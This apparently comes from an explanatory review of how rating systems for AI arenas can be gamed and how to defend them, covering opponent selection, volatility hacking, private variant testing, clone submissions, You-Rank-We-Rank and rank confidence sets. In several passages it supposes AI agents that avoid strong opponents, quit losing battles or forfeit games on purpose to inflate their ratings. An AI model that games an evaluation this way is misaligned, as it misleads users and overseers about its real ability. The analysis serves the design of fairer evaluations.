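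$$K(x,y)\,\big[\sigma(x^*,y)-\sigma(x,y)\big]$$

Bodwin and Zhang call a system opponent indifferent if this quantity is the same for every $y$. Such systems exist, but they can't describe a game with many levels of skill. The proof has three main steps:

1. Compare two opponents for a player whose current rating is $x$ and true rating is $y$. One opponent has rating $x$ and the other has rating $y$. The difference in win probability is the same in both cases, so indifference requires the same number of points at stake. Extending this argument shows that $K$ must be constant.
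2. With $K$ constant, the difference $\sigma(x^*,y)-\sigma(x,y)$ can't depend on $y$. This forces the win probability into the form $\sigma(x,y)=\beta(x)-\beta(y)+\tfrac12$ for some function $\beta$.
3. In that form, leads over 50% add up. If A beats B in 75% of games and B beats C in 75%, A must beat C in 100%. There is no room for a fourth player whom C beats in 75%, because A would need to win 125% of the time.

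A chain in which each player beats the next with probability $p$ can therefore contain at most $2p/(2p-1)$ players. The limit is three players at 75%, six at 60% and eleven at 55%. Chess has far longer chains, with experts reliably beating hobbyists who reliably beat beginners. Bodwin and Zhang say that a rating system has "full scale" if it allows an endless chain for some $p$ above one half, and they prove that no opponent-indifferent system has full scale.

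They then relax the requirement so that indifference only has to hold for reasonably close opponents, meaning that the win probability is within a margin $P$ of 50% under both the player's current rating and its true rating. This version allows endless chains, because leads only have to add up locally. A system meets it exactly when $K$ is constant within the margin and the win probability there again takes the form $\beta(x)-\beta(y)+\tfrac12$.

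A stricter version also requires players to be indifferent between two opponents who are misrated by the same amount. Only systems with a constant $K$ and a win probability that is linear within the margin satisfy it. Sonas (2002) had already proposed such a system in *The Sonas Rating Formula*, replacing Elo's curve with a line on which each rating point is worth 0.1164 percentage points, levelling off near 0 and 100%. He wanted to improve predictive accuracy and did not consider strategic players.

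If we ignore White's advantage and keep $K$ at 32, a player overrated by 100 points would lose an average of 3.7 points per game under this line against every opponent within range, so meeting a 1700 opponent instead of a 1450 one no longer helps. But the line levels off at a gap of about 425 points, which restores the incentive to choose much stronger opponents. The same 1500 player would lose an average of only 0.9 points against a 1900 opponent and nothing against a 1950 one. A platform that relied on this system would also have to prevent very lopsided pairings.

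### The straight line has to be true

The theorem assumes that actual results follow the rating system's win probabilities. Sonas first tested his line on 266,000 games played between 1994 and 2001, and it fitted better than Elo's table. A 100-point favourite scored slightly over 61%, not the 64% the table predicted, so favourites were losing rating points for normal results. Sonas estimated that Garry Kasparov lost about 15 points this way in 2000, but Vladimir Kramnik lost only one or two because his opponents were stronger on average, as many of his games were against Kasparov. The mix of opponents can therefore affect a player's rating even when nobody is being strategic.

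A larger dataset weakened the case for the line. In *The Elo rating system*, Sonas (2011) analysed 1.54 million games rated by FIDE, the international chess federation, and found that the line held only among strong players. Across all players, the results followed an Elo-shaped curve once he shrank every rating gap by a sixth. He concluded that his earlier sample had been too narrow. According to FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), the federation compressed its ratings on March 1, 2024, so that results would match its table of expected scores. That change built on another proposal by Sonas.

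If an arena uses the Sonas line when its results follow the Elo curve, it gives players a new reason to be selective about opponents. With a $K$ of 32, a correctly rated player would gain 0.9 points per game against opponents 200 points weaker and lose 1.8 against opponents 400 points weaker. FIDE once gave players a similar incentive by treating every rating gap above 400 points as 400, which capped the favourite's expected score at 92%. Players with leads of 700 to 900 points actually scored 98 to 100%, so Sonas calculated that they could expect to gain 5 to 10 points for every ten such games.

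A simpler option for an AI arena is to pair systems whose ratings are already close. Elo's expected-score curve is nearly straight around 50%, so the overrated player in the example would lose an average of 4.6 points against a 1450 opponent and 4.2 against a 1550 one, and would gain little by choosing between them.

### When losing on purpose pays

Some rating systems give players a reason to lose. Glicko-2 tracks each player's volatility, a measure of how erratic their results are, and adjusts ratings more when volatility is high. Pokémon Go players exploited this through what Bodwin and Zhang call volatility hacking. A player first loses many games to reach weak opponents, then alternates wins and losses, which raises volatility while keeping the rating about level. When the player starts winning consistently, each win raises the rating far more than usual, and it climbs well above its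 starting point.

The programming contest site TopCoder had the same weakness. *We broke Topcoder ratings* (EbTech, 2021) simulated exploiting it, using a leading competitor's real contest history. In the simulation, he played normally for 45 rounds, came last on purpose whenever his rating was above 2975 during the next 45, and then played normally for another 15. His rating reached 3807, compared with 3284 for honest play. This is a single simulated career, chosen to show how large the effect can be.

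Ebtekar and Liu show in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) that a platform can make large changes to erratic players' ratings without rewarding deliberate losses. In their system, turning a loss into a win always raises the player's score for that round, and a higher score never lowers the player's later rating. An arena that adopted Glicko-2 for its accuracy would need a similar protection, especially if agents could easily lose by forfeiting.

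### What changes when the arena refits every result

Bodwin and Zhang's impossibility theorem doesn't cover a Bradley-Terry fit to the whole history, because that fit uses more than the latest game. The fit has no current rating to protect or correct. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, choosing opponents based on one's own rating doesn't change the values the ratings converge to.

A full fit also corrects the unfairness of meeting an underrated opponent. Langholf proposes computing ratings from the whole record, with expected results based on the final ratings. This is a Bradley-Terry fit with a small penalty on large strengths, much like those CoArena and Game Arena use. Once later battles show that an opponent rated 1450 should be rated 1550, the fit re-evaluates the earlier losses to it. Langholf claims only that this makes avoidance less attractive, which is right, since the correction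 happens only if the opponent keeps playing.

A system with a rating inflated by luck can still slow its correction by avoiding informative battles. Suppose a system has won 55 of its first 100 battles against equals, which puts it 35 points too high. Another 100 battles against equals would cut the expected error to 17 points. Against opponents 400 points stronger, 100 battles carry only a third as much information and would cut the error to 26. If the system stops playing, the error stays at 35. These differences fade if the system goes on collecting informative battles, whereas under sequential Elo a selective system can stay ahead indefinitely.

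Other problems carry over in full. The 294-point gap between A and C and the 120 points gained from aborted losses both come from fits to all results at once. Kasparov's handicap carries over too. If favourites score less than the curve predicts, a system that mostly meets weaker opponents gets too low a rating, however often the arena refits.

### What an arena can do about it

Bodwin and Zhang mention games with random matchmaking in which a player can abort without penalty after seeing the opponent's rating. The most direct remedy is to hide the opponent until both sides have committed to the battle. Blind pairing prevents agents from choosing or avoiding particular opponents. An agent can still quit once a battle goes badly, and it may recognise its opponent from the first few moves. Owners also can't check in advance that two programs are compatible or keep two of their own bots apart,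 so the platform has to do both. Spectators lose little if the names appear afterwards.

Scoring every refusal as a loss is a stronger deterrent. If A refuses C in the circle and each refusal counts as a win for C, A drops from first place to last, 145 points behind C. Quitting a losing battle no longer helps either. But C's rating then rises from battles that never took place. On a site with open challenges, the rule would also invite abuse, since a strong bot could repeatedly challenge a weaker one and collect a win from every refusal. The rule works better where the platform assigns opponents, though even there it wouldn't deter an agent that deliberately takes losses to raise its volatility.

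The rule mainly hurts participants with technical faults. A system that wins half its battles but loses its connection in 5% of them, at random, would drop 17 points. If faults have nothing to do with the likely result, leaving out or replaying the affected battles gives the right rating with only some loss of precision. That is a good reason to excuse faults, but an arena can't rely on the participant's report of one. The platform should confirm the fault from its logs and schedule a replay against the same opponent, as Game Arena's scheduler can after an invalid session.

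Excluding real faults inflates a rating, just as deliberate quitting would, if the faults happen mostly in difficult positions. An arena can check for this by comparing fault rates across opponents. If an agent has faults in 5 of 500 battles against weaker opponents and 20 of 500 against stronger ones, the difference is about three standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. The arena should then stop excusing the faults or report a range for the rating. If a rating is meant to show how well an agent would serve a user, a timeout should count like any other failure.

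Publishing refusal rates is easier and punishes nobody. It doesn't correct a rating, but it lets readers calculate how much the missing battles could have changed it. The platform has to report the rates by opponent, since an overall refusal rate of 2.5% could mean that a system never plays one of its 40 opponents. It also has to record every pairing it offers. On a site like Lichess, a bot can avoid challenging strong opponents without creating any refusals to count.

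A minimum number of distinct opponents is easy to enforce and can work well against farming. In the four-system example, a minimum of two would force X to play Y as well as Z. X would then have the same two opponents as W and a worse record against them, and W would return to first place if those pairs met equally often. The rule doesn't help with the circle unless the minimum includes everyone, and in a field of 40 a system can meet a minimum of 20 while skipping its most difficult opponents. Requiring opponents from every part of the rating range prevents some of this skipping. A high minimum also requires many battles. At 30 battles against each of 20 opponents, a newcomer needs 600 before it appears on the leaderboard, and many of them will be lopsided.

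| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind pairing | Choosing or avoiding opponents before a battle | Quitting during a battle; recognising opponents by their play | Platform must handle compatibility and shared ownership |
| Refusals scored as losses | Gains from avoiding opponents or quitting | Deliberate losses | Penalises faults; gives opponents unearned wins |
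| Published refusal rates | Hidden refusals | The bias in the rating itself | Complete logs, broken down by opponent |
| Minimum number of distinct opponents | Farming one or two weak opponents | Skipping the most difficult opponents | More battles before a system is ranked |

Secrecy is a weaker defence. Bodwin and Zhang report that one chess rating system, URS, keeps some parameters secret so that players can't optimise against them. They object that this also makes wrongly entered results and software bugs harder to find. The Lichess post raises the possibility of showing suspected abusers a false rating, which would somewhat reduce trust in the site if players found out. Bodwin and Zhang leave open a milder version, in which players see one rating and the platform calculates changes from another.

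These comparisons rest on arithmetic and on experience with human players, not on trials in AI arenas. For arenas that assign opponents, they favour keeping the opponent hidden, replaying battles when the platform itself detects a fault, scoring any other refusal as a loss and publishing the counts. Where participants choose their own opponents, automatic losses are too easy to abuse, so the arena would do better to require opponents from across the rating range and publish who has refused whom.

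## Private testing, withdrawn scores and duplicate submissions

A provider may be able to choose which of its scores the public sees, even if it can't choose its opponents. It can enter several versions of a model, wait for their ratings and publish only the highest. The published rating will tend to be too high even if every battle in the record is fair and complete.

Suppose a provider tests ten equally good versions, the arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points, and the provider publishes only the highest rating. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the published rating will be too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, or about 15 points. In 22% of such cases, the whole of the usual 95% confidence interval will lie above the true rating.

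The excess grows slowly with the number of variants and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. The table uses the standard error for even matches, which is 347 points divided by that square root.

| Equal variants tested | Excess with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
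| 27 | 22.0 | 12.7 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 24.7 | 14.3 | 7.8 |

### Private variants on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how providers used private testing on Arena. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. The paper discloses that the study began when Cohere noticed that one of its models seemed to appear less often than competing models.

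*The Leaderboard Illusion* combines about two million battle records with leaderboard snapshots covering 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena's released records leave out private models, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the live site between January and March 2025. Their script asked the anonymous models who they were, then asked an easy question such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from conversations that reveal a model's identity, so the collection shouldn't have affected the ratings.

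The researchers traced 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They traced ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard. The attributions rely on the models' answers about their own identity, which can be wrong. For example, Arena's own experimental routers, which pass prompts on to other models, returned answers identifying them as OpenAI or Google systems. The researchers identified seven of Meta's 27 variants from four or fewer answers each, and excluding those seven would leave 20.

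In its reply, Arena didn't dispute the count but argued that any provider could test as many variants as the platform had capacity for, and that large labs test more because they develop more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for labs like xAI or OpenAI. Arena also rejected the charge of an "unstated policy" because its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every provider to test several variants, which suggests that the existing one did not make this clear. The evidence therefore shows that a few companies tested many variants at once, but not whether Arena would have turned others away or whether they didn't know to ask.

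### Luck and real improvement

The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated a provider that tests 20 variants of differing quality and found that the best one scored about 50 points above the average. A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which contradicts the paper's text and appendix. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, which the researchers chose. It estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

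These figures measure different things. Let $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ be the spread in the variants' real strengths, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ the standard error of each rating, and $e_N$ the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, which is 1.87 for 20 variants. The best observed score then exceeds the average strength by

$$e_N\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}=\underbrace{\frac{e_N\,\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}}_{\text{better model}}+\underbrace{\frac{e_N\,\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

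A 50-point lift from testing 20 variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, noise accounts for 6.3 points of standard error, so about 47 of the 50 points would come from choosing a better variant and only about 3 from luck. The 47 points would remain with more votes because they reflect a real difference in how well the released model does on Arena. Singh and colleagues, however, call the whole lift inflation that doesn't vanish with more votes.

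The two sides' figures for the gain from luck alone are fairly close. The paper's appendix gives an excess of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, but the approximation it uses is too high for so few variants, and the exact average is 14.3. If a third of the votes are ties counted as half-wins, the standard error shrinks and the excess falls to just under 12, close to Arena's figure of +11.

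Arena is therefore right that a large gain has to come from a better model, and it adds that helping providers find their best model is good. But "better" here means that Arena's voters prefer the model on Arena's prompts. A provider that tests 20 variants can pick the one those voters like most, while a competitor that enters one model has to guess what they will like. The leaderboard may rank the two released models correctly and still be weak evidence of which provider makes better models in general.

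Singh and colleagues also tried selection on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That explanation is correct, because identical copies with intervals of about plus or minus 21 points should differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a provider that published only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

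### Who gets the battles, and the data

Singh and colleagues also compared how often Arena showed each provider's models. For each provider, they found the highest share of a single day's battles that included any one of its models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview appeared in 34 of the 100 battles they collected on February 28, 2025, and an unreleased Google model appeared in 52 of 152 on January 31, about 34% in both cases. The highest share was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta, and about 3% for the startup Reka and the non-profit Allen AI.

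Comparing peaks has the same best-of-many effect, because a provider with more models has more chances of a high reading. If a model's true rate were 10%, the highest of 50 daily readings would average about 16%, so luck can't explain 34%. Arena replied that the extra battles go to the best models, whoever makes them. The GPT-4.5 preview was also only one day old at its peak. The figures show that models were sampled unequally, but they can't show whether this was due to favouritism towards a provider or a preference for new or strong models.

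If the Bradley-Terry model holds, extra battles don't raise a model's rating, but they do give more data to a provider that serves the model through its own API, because it receives every prompt sent to the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected to an earlier version of the fully open-source figure, arguing that open models had 40.9%. Adding the share for open-weight models, such as Llama, to the 8.9% gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's count.

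Singh and colleagues tested how useful this data is by fine-tuning a small Cohere model on three training mixes. They compared each resulting model with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
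| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled (the paper's "112%" gain), but general knowledge didn't improve. Arena replied that ArenaHard involves no human votes and isn't representative of the live arena. The experiment does show that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but nobody measured how many rating points that would add. Providers could also benefit from seeing the same prompts again, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts in Cohere's logs reappeared word for word in January.

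The paper's criticism of removals is partly convincing. By April 2025, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Arena promised to mark retired models and now publishes a list. The evidence of bias against open models is weaker. About 88% of open models had become inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. With about 120 models in each group, that difference is only 1.7 standard errors.

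Singh and colleagues simulated how removing a model can change a ranking. They ran 2,000 battles among four models while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. One model, D, lost 90% of its battles with another, B, on the first kind of task but won most of them on the second. Removing D halfway through changed the ranking because D's record then came mostly from the first kind of task. The win rates were invented, so the simulation doesn't measure how much removals affect Arena.

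### How long the excess lasts

A rating inflated by lucky votes stays too high only while those votes still count. Suppose a variant's rating is 11 points too high after 3,000 private votes, and the arena pools those votes with new ones. Another 3,000 votes would reduce the excess to 5.5 points, and 27,000 new votes would reduce it to about 1. If the arena discarded the private votes instead, the excess would disappear at once, but the new rating would be uncertain until enough votes came in.

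In its reply, Arena promised to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if more than ten models had been privately tested in parallel. Under its policy of April 30, 2026, Arena marks any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have arrived, however many variants the provider tested. Arena doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether it ever drops the pre-release votes. If it kept 2,000 of them and removed the label after 2,000 fresh ones, the top scorer among ten equally strong variants would still be rated about 6 points too high.

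The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and still lets providers keep the other scores private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. If each variant received 3,000 votes, reducing the number of equal variants from 27 to three would cut the excess from 12.7 points to 5.4. Publishing every score would show readers how many variants the provider tried, but it wouldn't correct the winner's rating. Dropping all pre-release votes at launch would remove the excess without restricting tests or exposing unreleased models, but the new score would take time to settle.

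### Why clones pay when every entry is public

Dropping private votes doesn't help if a provider enters all its variants publicly. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study this case under conditions that favour the arena. Every vote follows the Bradley-Terry model, each pair receives the same number of votes, $s$, and nobody can withdraw a score. A provider wants to have the top model on one or more leaderboards, such as those for all models, open-weight models or models below a certain price. The arena can't tell whether two entries are clones.

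Adding a clone has two effects:

- The lottery-ticket effect: the clone receives its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky rating. The provider benefits from whichever copy does best.
- The new-competitor effect: every other model now has battles against the clone as well, which changes the fitted ratings slightly. This can help or hurt the provider.

If 20 providers each enter one equally good model, each has a 5% chance of finishing first. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the 24 entries, and its chance rises to 21%. With enough copies, its chance can approach 100%.

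Hays and colleagues state a theorem that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, submitting another copy of a model always helps its provider, provided the model has a real chance of winning a leaderboard that matters to the provider and the provider isn't already certain to win it. The published proof overstates the benefit. It assumes that an original and its clone are no more likely to both beat the field than two independent entries would be. But the original and clone face the same rivals, and a rival with a lucky rating can beat both. Suppose two providers have equally good models and one enters its model twice. By symmetry, that provider's chance of first place is two thirds, but the proof's inequality would require at least three quarters. The clone still helps here, since the chance was one half without it, but the theorem needs a different argument.

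The simulations don't depend on that step. Hays and colleagues took Arena's leaderboards as they stood on January 1, 2026, treated the published scores as the models' true strengths, and simulated new votes, using each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair of models. They then added one to five clones of each model in turn and recorded the rank of the highest-ranked copy.

On the Coding, Expert and Multiturn leaderboards, which averaged fewer than 30 votes per pair, adding a single clone raised some models by about eight places on average. Further clones raised them higher, but by slightly less each time. The gains were much smaller on the Text leaderboard, where each pair had more votes, and almost disappeared for the very best and very worst models.

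Leaderboard places are easy to gain when many models have similar ratings. According to Hays and colleagues, the top model on Arena beat the 20th in only 58% of battles, which corresponds to a lead of 56 rating points, or about 3 points per place. At that spacing, a model that gained 15 points by luck would rise about five places.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, which makes each provider commit in advance to an order for its own models. It works as follows:

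1. Each provider submits its models and ranks them from best to worst.
2. The arena collects votes and fits Bradley-Terry ratings as usual.
3. The arena goes down each provider's list and lowers any model that scored above one listed ahead of it. A model's corrected rating is the lowest among its own and those of the provider's higher-listed models.
4. The arena ranks all models by their corrected ratings and breaks ties within a provider by that provider's list.

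In symbols, with $\hat R$ for fitted and $\check R$ for corrected ratings,

$$\check R_j=\min\{\hat R_k:\ k=j\ \text{or the provider lists } k \text{ above } j\}$$

Suppose a provider enters two copies of a model, which score 1,250 and 1,265. An ordinary leaderboard would show the provider's best model at 1,265. Under the new rule, if the provider listed the first copy on top, both copies get 1,250. The provider couldn't know in advance which copy would score higher, so the top-listed copy's expected rating is the same as if it had been the only entry.

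Using the minimum matters because averaging would still reward duplicate submissions. In a related method for academic peer review, which the ICML conference has tried, authors rank their own papers, and scores that contradict the ranking are averaged. Averaging would give both copies in the example 1,257.5. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, a provider with two copies would still gain about 2.8 points on average from its top-listed copy, half of what it gains with no correction.

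The clone guarantee holds whatever order a provider submits. With enough models and votes, a provider can gain at most a small amount by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. Hays and colleagues summarise the limit on that gain as of order $1/\sqrt{s}$, so four times as many votes per pair would halve it. They measure the gain on a scale where 1 means winning every leaderboard the provider cares about.

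The detailed result is weaker than this summary. With $m$ models, the bound on the new-competitor effect is

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt m}+\frac{C_m}{\sqrt s}$$

Only the second term shrinks as votes accumulate, and $C_m$ depends on the number of models. The paper gives no values for the constants, so an arena can't calculate how much a clone could still gain. The simulations, which are a better guide, showed that clones gained almost nothing on average when providers ranked their models correctly, though a few models moved up by about two places.

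### When providers rank their own models badly

The protection against clones doesn't require providers to list their models in the correct order, but the accuracy of the leaderboard does. Hays and colleagues prove that if every provider's list is correct, the correction never increases the largest error on the leaderboard. Suppose two models have true ratings of 1,250 and 1,230 but score 1,240 and 1,260. The correction lowers the second model's score to 1,240, which reduces the largest error from 30 points to 10.

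Individual ratings can still become less accurate. If a provider has ten equally good models, the lowest-ranked one has the lowest of ten scores. With a standard error of 10 points, that score is about 15 points too low on average. Publishing only the highest of the ten would overstate a model's rating by the same amount.

A wrong list does more damage, because if a provider lists a 1,150 model above a 1,250 model, both end up at 1,150, however many votes arrive. In the simulations, the corrected ranking was closer to the truth on all six leaderboards when the lists were correct, and it usually stayed closer when they contained errors. The advantage disappeared once the errors reversed roughly as many pairs as there were models. For 300 models, that is only about 300 of 44,850 pairs, or under 1%. If the models were spread evenly over 600 rating points, errors of about 3.5 points in the providers'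 estimates would reverse that many.

Providers may also have a reason to list their models in an order they know is wrong. Suppose a provider's closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model, but only the open-weight model has a chance of winning a leaderboard. If the closed model is listed first and scores low by chance, it lowers the open-weight model's score, so the provider does better by listing the open-weight model first.

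Hays and colleagues offer two variants for these problems. The first applies the correction only between models whose confidence intervals overlap, so votes eventually override a wrong list. Clones usually remain subject to the correction because their intervals overlap. The second applies the correction separately on each leaderboard, so the closed model can't affect the open-weight leaderboard. Providers that enter each model once then have no reason to submit a false order, but two models can appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards.

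Private testing can help providers rank their models honestly, because comparing a few models from one provider takes relatively few votes. Hays and colleagues add the condition that those votes must not count towards the public rating.

Real arenas also accept new models continually, whereas the proof assumes that every provider submits its list before any votes arrive. A provider could enter a clone, see its score, list another clone above it and repeat until one scored well by chance. The arena could prevent this by adding every new entry to the bottom of the provider's list, but then a new flagship model could never score higher than its predecessor.

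The mechanism also doesn't address clones that exploit misspecification. In the circle where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, A is 23 points ahead of B when all pairs meet equally often. If the provider of both B and C enters a second copy of C, A has two difficult opponents and B has two easy ones. B's average win rate rises to 57% and A's falls to 50%, which puts B 35 points ahead of A. More votes wouldn't change this order, and the correction doesn't change B's rating because the provider lists B first.

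## How certain a published rank is

A Bradley-Terry fit ranks systems even when they perform equally well. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, simulated three models that each gave 1,000 random yes-or-no answers. All three had an accuracy of 50%, but the Bradley-Terry ranking consistently favoured one of them. Arena also gives every model a unique rank, so one model comes first even when the votes can't separate the leaders.

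### From intervals for ratings to sets of ranks

An interval around a rating covers the error in that rating only. A rank also depends on every other rating, and inferring it from the individual intervals can lead to two kinds of mistake.

Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two systems are tied. Suppose two ratings have independent standard errors of 10 points. Each 95% interval extends 19.6 points either side of the rating, so the intervals overlap until the ratings are about 39 points apart. But the standard error of the difference is only about 14 points, so a gap of 28 is already significant at the 5% level.

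With many systems, the overlap rule is too lenient instead. Fifty equally strong systems form 1,225 pairs, and the highest and lowest ratings will often be far apart by chance. If every standard error is 10 points, at least one pair of intervals will fail to overlap about 81% of the time.

A safer approach starts with intervals that contain all the true ratings at once with 95% probability. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (2021) proves that the set of orders compatible with such intervals contains the true order at least 95% of the time. The real figure is usually higher, so the set is larger than it needs to be. Sargent and colleagues work with the differences between ratings directly:

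1. They estimate the gap between every two systems and its standard error.
2. They simulate the errors of all the gaps together and find a multiplier $c$ such that, in 95% of simulations, no gap is wrong by more than $c$ standard errors.
3. They certify that one system is better than another if the estimated gap exceeds $c$ standard errors.
4. They count the certified results. With $K$ systems, the rank set of system $i$ runs from

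$$1+\#\{\text{systems certified better than } i\}\quad\text{to}\quad K-\#\{\text{systems certified worse than } i\}$$

The multiplier is 1.96 for a single pair. If the errors are independent and equal, it rises to 2.73 for five systems, 3.16 for ten and about 4 for fifty. The next table applies the method to five invented systems, each with a standard error of 10 points, so a gap must exceed 39 points to be statistically significant.

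| System | Rating | Certified better | Certified worse | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,060 | None | D, E | 1–3 |
| B | 1,050 | None | D, E | 1–3 |
| C | 1,030 | None | E | 1–4 |
| D | 1,000 | A, B | E | 3–4 |
| E | 950 | A, B, C, D | None | 5 |

All five sets are correct together with 95% probability. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for this kind of inference, distinguishes these simultaneous sets from marginal ones. A marginal set covers the rank of one chosen system. It can be narrower, but it suits only a reader who picked the system before seeing the results. Someone who looks up whichever model ranked first needs a simultaneous set.

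Real rank sets can be very wide. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's math leaderboard in which the top model had a rank set of 1 to 29. The sets of the top five models averaged 27 possible ranks. The votes therefore couldn't rule out that 28 other models were better than the leader, though this doesn't make 29th place as likely as first. Much of the width comes from models having similar ratings. Near the top of Arena's overall ranking, neighbouring models are about 3 points apart, so a margin of 40 points spans about 13 places.

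An arena is more likely to certify the best model if it chooses pairs for that purpose. In the ten-model tests by Sargent and colleagues, random pairing certified the correct winner in 38% of trials. Concentrating battles on models that could still be first raised this to 52%. Adding an AI judge's predictions through their PP-Rank method raised it to 74%.

These guarantees are approximate and become more accurate as votes accumulate. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) notes that earlier rank sets are also approximate, and constructs exact ones for data such as votes for political parties. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) offers exact guarantees for a broader class of models. Exact guarantees matter most for new systems with few battles.

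A rank set also applies only to the ranking it was computed for. A model can have a well-determined overall rank and still do much better or worse on one kind of task. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) therefore let the ranking vary with the prompt and build rank sets for each context.

### Checking the leaderboard every day

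A 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong if the platform calculates it once, after a number of votes fixed in advance. But people check leaderboards repeatedly as votes come in, and each check is another chance to see a misleading result. For two equal systems, the chance of at least one false "significant" difference rises from 5% with one check to about 8% with two evenly spaced checks and 19% with ten.

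Stopping a comparison based on its results so far makes this worse, because a lucky run can end the comparison early, as can happen with Game Arena's scheduler. A provider that announces first place on the day its model gets there benefits from luck in the same way.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured how repeated checking affects errors in ranks. They simulated six equally accurate models on a benchmark and examined the standings 200 times. Rank sets with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30 to 51% of runs.

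An anytime-valid method keeps the total chance of error to at most 5%, however often anyone checks the results and whatever makes them stop. One such method tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets a tenth of what they have on A before every battle with B, at even odds. A win for A multiplies the money by 1.1, and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. If A is no better than B, the money doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The platform can therefore check after every battle and declare A better as soon as the total reaches 20.

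If A wins 60% of the battles, the gambler has about 4.5 units after 100 battles and 20.3 after 200. The same win rate would be significant under an ordinary one-sided test after about 70 battles, provided that someone had fixed that number beforehand. Part of the difference is due to the stake. Staking a fifth is best for a 60% win rate and would take about 150 battles, but nobody knows the win rate in advance. Khosravi and Huo therefore average five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%.

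To get ranks, the method lists every possible order of the models, including ties. Each order implies that certain bets shouldn't pay off. When the average wealth from those bets reaches 20, the method permanently discards the order. It reports only what all the remaining orders agree on. Three models have 13 possible orders and eight have 545,835, so larger sets of models need shortcuts. Even when a platform looks at the results only once, at a planned point halfway through, the method certified about as many comparisons as the strongest ordinary procedure.

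Khosravi and Huo's method requires every model to answer the same items, so it can't be used for arena battles. For those, they point to *Anytime-valid inference for online ranking of large language models* (Gu and colleagues, 2026), whose method allows the platform to choose pairs adaptively. The method divides the permitted error equally among all ordered pairs. Fifty systems have 2,450 of these, so a gambler would need 49,000 units instead of 20. In the example above, that takes about 720 battles between A and B instead of 200. The method then infers further comparisons by transitivity, so if A is above B and B is above C, it places A above C. That step requires a consistent order, which the three systems that beat each other in a circle don't have.

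### Votes that belong together

Platforms often estimate uncertainty by resampling. They draw votes at random from the record, with repeats, until they have a new set of the original size, then refit the ratings. They do this many times, and the spread of the refitted ratings gives the standard error. Drawing single votes treats every vote as independent, which makes the standard error too small if votes come in related groups.

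If each voter casts $m$ votes and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If 100 people cast 10 votes each and the correlation between votes by the same person is 0.1, the variance of a rating is 1.9 times what it would be if all 1,000 votes were independent, so a standard error of 11 points becomes 15. Resampling voters, and keeping each person's votes together, accounts for this increase.

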